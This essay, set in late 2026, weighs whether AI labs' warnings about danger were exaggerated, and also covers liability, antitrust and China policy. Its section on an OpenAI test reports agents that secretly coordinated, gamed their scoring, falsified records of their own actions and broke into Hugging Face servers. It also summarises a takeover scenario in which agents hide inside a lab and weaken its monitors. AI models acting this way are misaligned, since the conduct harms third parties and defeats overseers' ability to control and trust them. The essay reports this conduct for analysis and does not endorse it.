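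These principles supplied some of the detail missing from the September outline, including how long to wait. Amodei also addressed liability, the subject on which Bessent had pressed the labs hardest. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He disagreed with people who think liability is enough by itself, and wanted regulation as well. His support for liability contradicts Bessent's suggestion that the labs were warning of disaster to avoid being held liable for it, but Amodei published the passage eight weeks after the interview.

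## Whether the warnings were exaggerated

A warning is alarmist if it goes further than the evidence supports. Critics who call the labs alarmist often also say that the people giving the warnings profit from them and that the warnings have turned the public against AI. Both claims could be true of an accurate warning, so neither shows that the labs exaggerated. Whether they did depends on the evidence of danger. Most of the evidence Amodei cited in September came from one accident (the break-in at Hugging Face) and one trend (the growing use of AI to build AI).

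### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which proved the attack had worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, on isolated virtual computers without internet access. It gave them fewer safeguards than the models it sells, to measure what they could do.

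Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found when OpenAI let them examine the records. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They gained nothing by it, because the program made no such check. OpenAI's account puts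 more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but took part anyway. Others declined to join for that reason.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. OpenAI found no wider damage to those services and no effect on its customers' data. Amodei conceded in his essay that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

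OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but its account includes reasons for calm. It repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It already had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and the internet as early as late May, and the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand what was happening. The incident is therefore good evidence that a leading lab can lose track of its agents, but much weaker evidence that nobody can contain them.

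The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not examine how far the break-in went or how good OpenAI's safeguards were, so the reassuring figures about monitoring come from OpenAI alone.

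### From the incident to Amodei's forecast

Amodei forecast that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be far worse than anything that happened in July. It would also require several conditions, and researchers have observed only some of them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents get out of a test and into other companies' systems | Observed in July, with reduced safeguards |
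| Hundreds of agents cooperate on an attack nobody asked for | Observed in July |
| Agents become capable of taking over much of the internet | Extrapolated from recent progress |
| Agents are still as badly aligned as they were in July | Assumed |
| Agents try to keep control of the computers they enter | Extrapolated, since the July agents mostly wanted to pass a test |
| Defenders around the world fail to remove them | Extrapolated, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack within about five days |

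Labs can do the most about the fourth step. After the incident, OpenAI began training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. If that works, a more capable swarm would not necessarily be more dangerous. But OpenAI shelved a new model in September over doubts about whether it would follow instructions, which suggests that the problem remained.

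Amodei's statement about what such a swarm "could be capable of" is a claim about ability, not a prediction that an attack will happen. He gave a period of March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. I think the forecast is a reasonable worry for someone in his position, but the incident supports only its first part.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. The essay describes a sequence in which agents set up a hidden operation inside a lab, weaken the systems meant to catch them, and draw in newer models as the lab hands over more of its work. Cotra thought agents could probably take the first step in about six months.

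There is no scale for measuring distance to a takeover, so the 50% expresses how shocked Cotra was. The investigation also found little sign of the motive that this sequence needs. Agents did tamper with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, but these were small, obvious trials aimed at the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, in a short summary that shares the full report's title, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Cotra accepted that the agents hadn't tried very hard to hide, but fears that later agents will and that the next incident may be harder to notice.

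### Faster progress at Anthropic

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was recursive self-improvement. In September, outsiders mostly had to rely on the labs' own claims that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave them a partial check on those claims.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept a small team at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, doing the work of two or three full-time employees. The team studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 people. Its main measure was an index that combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

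METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with a clear standard of success. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

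The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica noted that it is unclear how well the result applies to complicated real-world work, where success is harder to score. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because of redactions that METR disclosed.

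This broadly supports Amodei's September claim that AI was advancing "drastically faster" mainly because of AI. A doubling would justify that phrase, but an increase of 1.4 times probably would not. The acceleration also begins in October 2025 in METR's data, well before summer 2026, when Amodei thought it began.

The more frightening claim is that the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if it does, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes a year to double the speed of research. If each doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next takes six months, because research is now twice as fast, and the one after that takes three. The intervals add up to two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so in theory the speed grows without limit before the end of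 the second year.

No real process keeps doubling faster and faster forever. Experiments need chips and time, and researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The practical question is how far the process gets before such limits stop it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes the idea harder to dismiss. But METR measured one change of speed at one company, not a series of doublings, each quicker than the last.

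There have been false alarms before. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. That is a good reason to discount an insider's certainty, but it is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which is based on measurements and reported with a wide margin of error.

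### What Hubinger's 10% means

The most quoted number in the debate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote in reply to Coxon's resignation posts that people at the labs "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". Pringle reversed the inequality, reporting a "low" chance of at most 10%. According to GDN Online, Hubinger had used "low" for the risk from existing models and was worried about their successors. Bessent, who spoke of a 10% chance, slightly understated Hubinger's estimate.

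Such a figure is a degree of belief, because there are no past cases to calculate it from, as there are for house fires. One common way to reach it is to break the disaster into steps, estimate the chance of each step if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For example, someone might give a 70% chance that a lab builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it is badly misaligned if so, and a 40% chance that it then kills everyone. The product is about 11%. Someone who chose 50%, 20% and 20% would get 2%. These numbers are illustrative and are not Hubinger's. GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how AI would cause extinction, and the reason he gave for his estimate was that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

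Other informed people have given much lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at about 0.4%. Estimates therefore depend heavily on who is asked, but these figures are old and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so they don't refute Hubinger.

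If humanity survives the decade, that won't prove Hubinger wrong, since he thinks survival is the more likely outcome. A number like his is mostly a way for experts to tell other people how worried they are, and presenting it as a measurement would be alarmist. Hubinger presented his as an opinion, writing "I personally think", but other people tend to drop that phrase when they repeat the number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher were reaching lawmakers, investors and ordinary people, most of whom had never heard of "p(doom)", the field's slang for such estimates.

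### Whether the labs gained from the warnings

The charge of self-interest takes two main forms. One is that frightening the government leads to rules that protect the biggest labs from competition. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, made a version of this charge in Paris in June 2025, when he said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei later called that an outrageous lie. Huang also had an interest, because Nvidia sells chips to the labs and would lose business if they slowed down.

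The other form of the charge is that the warnings advertise the product. Bessent's phrase "good business for them" sounds like this, but he was talking about warnings combined with a liability shield, which Anthropic had not requested. Without a shield, a public warning is a legal burden, because a company that has predicted a particular kind of harm will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

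Anthropic did have shares to sell. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was offering 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called this a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) said that the banks running it had also bought all 147 million extra shares available to them, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May.

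Anthropic's prospectus also contained warnings, including the one about existential risk in the leaked version. Cotra quotes the version filed in early November, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

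A warning about extinction seems unlikely to help sell shares. In his letter, Senator Moreno had assumed that Anthropic couldn't decently ask people to invest in something it said might kill them. But a prospectus is also poor evidence of what a company believes. Investors who lose money may sue over an omitted risk, so lawyers would rather include too many warnings than too few. The statement about faster progress is more ambiguous. Safety researchers read it as a danger sign, but an investor could read it as a promise of better products.

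Amodei's warnings did not visibly put buyers off. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) noted that the offering was the biggest ever despite fears of an AI bubble and public anxiety about the technology. That doesn't mean the warnings attracted buyers, who had the company's fast-growing revenue to consider, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had said nothing.

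The warnings could be true even if they helped Anthropic. A company that sells burglar alarms profits from news of burglaries, but that doesn't make the news false. A motive is still a reason to give less weight to somebody's word. If a lab would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of the danger, and people should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the lab.

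The motives of those giving the warnings matter least for the Hugging Face break-in, because the victim disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, and outsiders then read the transcripts. Motives matter more for METR's estimate, since Anthropic supplied the data and decided what the public could see. They matter most for Hubinger's figure, which is purely his judgment. But Hubinger also said that his employer was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote the company.

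### Whether the warnings caused the backlash

In November, Bessent made a different complaint, blaming tech companies for the public's hostility to AI. WORLD's *Bessent blames tech company messaging for AI backlash* (2026) reported this on 12 November, just over a week after the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. His claim is about what caused the hostility, so it could be correct even if every warning was accurate, since accurate warnings frighten people too.

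Bessent had some grounds for his criticism. Coxon's posts had more than 110 million views by 9 September, and Axios wrote that they had turned a specialist debate into a "gut-level question" for millions of people. However, view counts don't measure how many people saw the posts, let alone how many changed their minds.

Polls about why people worry offer less support for his view. In June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among those who rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common reason, given in their own words, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. The labs' warnings were mainly about catastrophe and lost jobs, so people seem to have developed that worry largely on their own.

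The Pew survey can't show what happened in the autumn of 2026, when the warnings became much louder. People are also poor judges of what influenced them. Someone who blames AI for a lost job or a higher electricity bill may have first made the connection after hearing a chief executive discuss it. A better test would survey the same people before and after the September warnings and compare those who had heard them with those who had not.

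"Messaging" also covers much more than alarm. Companies have told investors and customers, as good news, that AI will do the work of many employees. An office worker could find that more threatening than a forecast about superintelligence. If such sales talk caused much of the backlash, Bessent could be right to blame the companies, but asking Amodei to sound less alarmed would do little to fix it.

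## Whether companies can slow down without losing to rivals or to China

In the interview where he told worried labs to slow down, Bessent also said "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," as Stan reported. The two statements are compatible if only some American labs slow down. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Either company could have stopped for a few months and the best model in the world would still have been American.

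In September the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace. If all four had slowed down as Bessent recommended, Chinese labs would have gained on the United States. His advice is safe for the American lead only if most executives ignore it, and a lab that expects the others to ignore it has a good reason to ignore it too.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs must each choose between pacing and racing. The numbers below are invented to illustrate each lab's final gain, in any unit. If both pace, they share a healthy market and run less risk of an accident that would hurt them both. If both race, they spend most of their profits on computing power and run more risk of an accident. If only one races, it takes the other's customers.

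| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A gets one more by racing either way, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paced.

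Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both chief executives in the example will race even if they sincerely want a slower pace. Felstead (2026) uses the same reasoning in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* to explain why no lab stopped training after the 2023 open letter: none could be confident that the others would follow.

In the example, the labs choose only once, but real labs choose again with every model, so each can pace for as long as the other does and start racing if the other cheats. A lab that cheats then gains 1 unit now (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 units in every later round (1 instead of 3). If a lab values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, pacing forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Pacing is better whenever *d* is above one third, so even a lab that values each round half as much as the one before does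 better by pacing.

But each lab has to be able to see whether the other is cheating, which Amodei's embedded evaluators were meant to allow. The labs also have to expect to keep competing. If the first lab to automate AI research would get permanently ahead, it would have little reason to fear what its rival does afterward.

### What liability changes

Bessent's preferred safeguard, making labs pay for the harm they cause, changes the payoffs. Suppose that racing brings a probability *p* of an accident for which a court would award damages *D*, and that pacing brings no such risk. The expected payoff from racing then falls by *pD*, to 4 − *pD* against a rival that paces and 1 − *pD* against a rival that races. Pacing is still worth 3 and 0 respectively, so it becomes the better choice in both cases once *pD* exceeds 1. At a 10% chance of an accident, damages have to exceed 10, which is two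 and a half times the most a lab can gain by winning the race. At a 1% chance, they have to exceed 100.

This supports Bessent, because above the threshold each lab paces out of self-interest, without a treaty or any communication with its competitor, and both do better than they did by racing. It also justifies his refusal of a liability shield, because a shield would set *D* to zero and return the labs to the payoffs in the first table.

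However, a company can't pay more than it owns, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In the example, a lab worth 8 can lose at most 8, whatever the court awards, so a 10% chance of disaster costs it at most 0.8 on average. That is less than the 1 it gains by racing, so racing is profitable whether the damage would be 10 or 10,000.

The botnet Amodei feared might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion in its share sale, could perhaps cover that, though its shares would be worth far less after such an attack. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than American regulators use, the billion deaths in Gates's warning would come to $10,000 trillion, more than 6,000 times that valuation. Anthropic could not cover that, and no one would survive an extinction to sue.

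Economists usually suggest compulsory insurance or safety regulation when companies can't pay for the harm they might do. An insurer would want to inspect a lab before setting a premium, which would be another way to bring in outside assessors, but no insurer could cover a billion deaths either. For harms on that scale, Amodei has the better argument when he asks for regulation as well as liability, though Bessent has the better one for accidents that a lab could pay for.

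Liability also works against Bessent's other aim. American courts can collect damages from Anthropic or OpenAI but would struggle to collect them from a Chinese lab with few assets in the United States. If liability were strong enough to slow American labs, their Chinese competitors could keep racing at no extra cost.

### Competition law

The labs could also agree to slow down together, but that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

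Safety might not work as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition gives better results when it passed the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI labs more favorably, since most of the people at risk aren't party to any transaction. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

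The risk depends on the form of the slowdown, as this table based on Felstead's analysis sets out.

| Form of slowdown | Antitrust risk | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work | The labs need an auditor they all trust |
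| The labs sign an agreement with one another | High, because a court may treat it as illegal *per se* | Each lab must verify that the others have stopped |
| Congress orders labs to stop at set levels of capability | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass the law |

A pause among companies needs firm commitments, notice to the other labs, verification, and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

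On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, although the companies had signed no agreement to slow down. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They cited the chief executives' public replies to Amodei and the July statement by lab employees as evidence of a deal.

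Those replies are weak evidence, especially Musk's three-word reply. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be more interested in OpenAI's weeks of safety work with Anthropic and Google. The plaintiffs objected to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a lab slowing down by itself, which is what Bessent recommended.

The administration showed little interest in changing the law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quoted Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption. Senator Hawley, who wanted to make the labs more liable, ruled out any exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated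 slowdown, which is much broader than the "narrow waiver" for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

Some lawyers think the labs can do a lot without one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes give joint safety work some protection. Labs already share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though SpaceXAI is not a member. Just Security noted that formal guidance from the antitrust agencies often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent problem. These routes suit shared tests and incident warnings much better than a limit on the speed of development.

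The administration told the labs they were free to slow down but was hostile to letting them do it together. That left them only the option of slowing down alone, which, by the logic of the race example, hurts a lab most.

### What the labs have done

Both leading labs have nevertheless shown some restraint. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to a Fortune newsletter republished as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen the safeguards.

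Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the best example of a lab doing what Bessent recommended, because OpenAI voluntarily held back a nearly finished product over the kind of fault that safety researchers worry about.

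OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and drew level with Anthropic, so rejecting the earlier model seems to have delayed it by weeks and left it among the leaders. That supports Bessent, because it means a lab can reject a bad model and remain competitive. It is weaker evidence that a lab could slow down for a year, as Amodei had in mind, because OpenAI went straight on to the next model.

Anthropic's record is harder to judge. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. By June it said, in a statement Felstead quotes, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Both statements follow the same reasoning as the race example.

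Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked everyone to slow down, but on 9 November, eight weeks after his essay, the company released Fable 5.2. The model scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of normal progress, and the release moved the frontier forward faster than that trend.

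Amodei announced new restraints on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Amodei said this period could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

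These steps set Anthropic back, but less than they would have at another time. It had released its best model three weeks earlier and closed its share sale ten days earlier. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested a law might initially require. The difference gives some idea of how much longer a lab will wait if its competitors have to wait too.

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the commitments it had dropped in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and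 the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different aims probably signed for different reasons, so the number is stronger evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of a shared view of AI.

Amodei partly conceded the charge in his November essay. A leading company can pull others toward better practices, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought Anthropic's record justified this tradeoff, and said the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replied that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei admits this in a footnote, though he says the effect is weaker. The admission is awkward for Anthropic because it means the company could keep some of its good influence while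 doing less to speed up the race.

None of this shows whether Amodei is sincere, because a lab that wants everyone to slow down and a lab that only wants to win would both release their best model when a rival is about to catch up. Judging by their conduct so far, labs facing competition can hold back for a few weeks at a time, far less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted.

### How far behind Chinese models are

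Bessent told Axios that many Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones. He did not say what he was measuring, and such percentages can differ widely between tests, even for two American models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch's index, or 97% of Fable 5.2's score. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects as well as a professional, it scored only about half as high as Fable (about 21% to 41%), according to Anthropic's own release announcement.

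Epoch's index has no natural zero, much like the Fahrenheit scale, so percentages of it mean little. If taken literally, a Chinese model with 90% of Fable's score would be about 15 months behind at the usual rate of progress, and one with 80% would be two and a half years behind. Both gaps are longer than Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

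That estimate is almost a year old, but the best Chinese models are still some months behind. A seven-month gap would be about eight points on the index, which would put a Chinese model at 95% of Fable's score. Bessent was right that Chinese models are close and that American ones are better, but his percentages are too vague for policy. The government needs to know how long American labs could slow down before Chinese labs caught up.

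The United States has a clearer lead in computing power. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic called the democracies' advantage "substantial" and credited it to American and allied innovation and to export controls on chips. Companies use computing power both to train models and to run the agents that help with research, so a country with more of it can do more even with models of the same quality.

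### Whether pacing would give the lead away

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". The size of the lead makes this difficult. If it is seven months and American labs reach some critical level of capability a year later than they otherwise would, Chinese labs that keep up their present speed will get there five months before them. If American labs instead work at half speed for a year, the lead shrinks to one month. Delays of 14 days or six weeks fit easily within such a lead, but the year or two that Amodei wanted would preserve it only if Chinese labs slowed down as well.

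If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down somewhat too, even if nobody made them. They learn partly by copying the abilities of American models, as Bessent had complained, so they would have less to copy. Amodei's remark that a leader speeds up the whole field implies the same thing. But nobody has a good estimate of the effect, and a follower that knows a result is possible can often reach it without help.

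Amodei relies mainly on export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Mowshowitz reported that Amodei, in his November essay, supported three bills to tighten the controls and argued that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

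The government has moved toward his position on chips but rejected the slowdown. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had used such centers to get around the ban on importing the chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such centers.

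If every Chinese lab slowed by that much, American labs could also work at half speed and keep their current lead. That would make Amodei's claim true. But the estimate covers one company, which may have reasons to exaggerate the harm, and Chinese labs can respond by smuggling chips or using more Chinese-made ones.

Opponents think slowing down is a foolish gamble. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's view that everything depends on who wins. Recursive self-improvement strengthens this argument, because if AI speeds up AI research, a country that slows down at the wrong moment could fall behind a rival whose progress is compounding. But the same process should also widen the leader's advantage while it stays ahead, which would give American labs more room to slow down later. Much depends on when they slow down, and nobody knows when doing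 so would be a mistake.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions what a lead is worth. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, which also requires factories, energy, minerals and allies. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those unimportant. He is challenging Amodei, but the point also applies to Bessent. A lead in systems that might escape their makers' control protects nobody, and Bessent responded to that possibility by saying that labs should slow down.

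### Prospects for an agreement with China

Betz (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would go further than pacing and support a pause if it was global and verifiable and included China. A week earlier Amodei had called pausing "infeasible and undesirable", so he does not expect such a deal.

China has little reason to accept the deal he prefers, which would leave the export controls in place. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat works only if Washington is willing to withdraw it. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, China would get no relief from them by agreeing to slow down.

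In the last week of September, Trump said he did not want an AI safety agreement with China, Stan reported, within days of agreeing with Xi to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two positions are consistent, because telling a rival about an accident does not limit what either country builds. But in rejecting a safety agreement, the administration had ruled out the kind of deal that would let American labs slow down without falling behind.

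Beijing was no keener on a slowdown. On 14 September, according to Curi and Caputo, its Foreign Ministry said all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". An official who thinks American companies want to preserve their lead would naturally distrust a proposal from them that everyone slow down. China's leaders also worried about a different danger. According to Brown, the country's spy chief warned in September that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government.

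China's official language on AI changed in November. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

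The essay in the party journal *Qiushi* expresses nearly the same fear as Amodei's, and *Qiushi* publishes what the party wants its officials to read. But the essay is not an offer to negotiate, and Beijing may simply want Americans to slow down. Bessent could test how serious Beijing is by asking what limits China would accept on its own labs, though he would first need Trump's permission to discuss limits on American ones.
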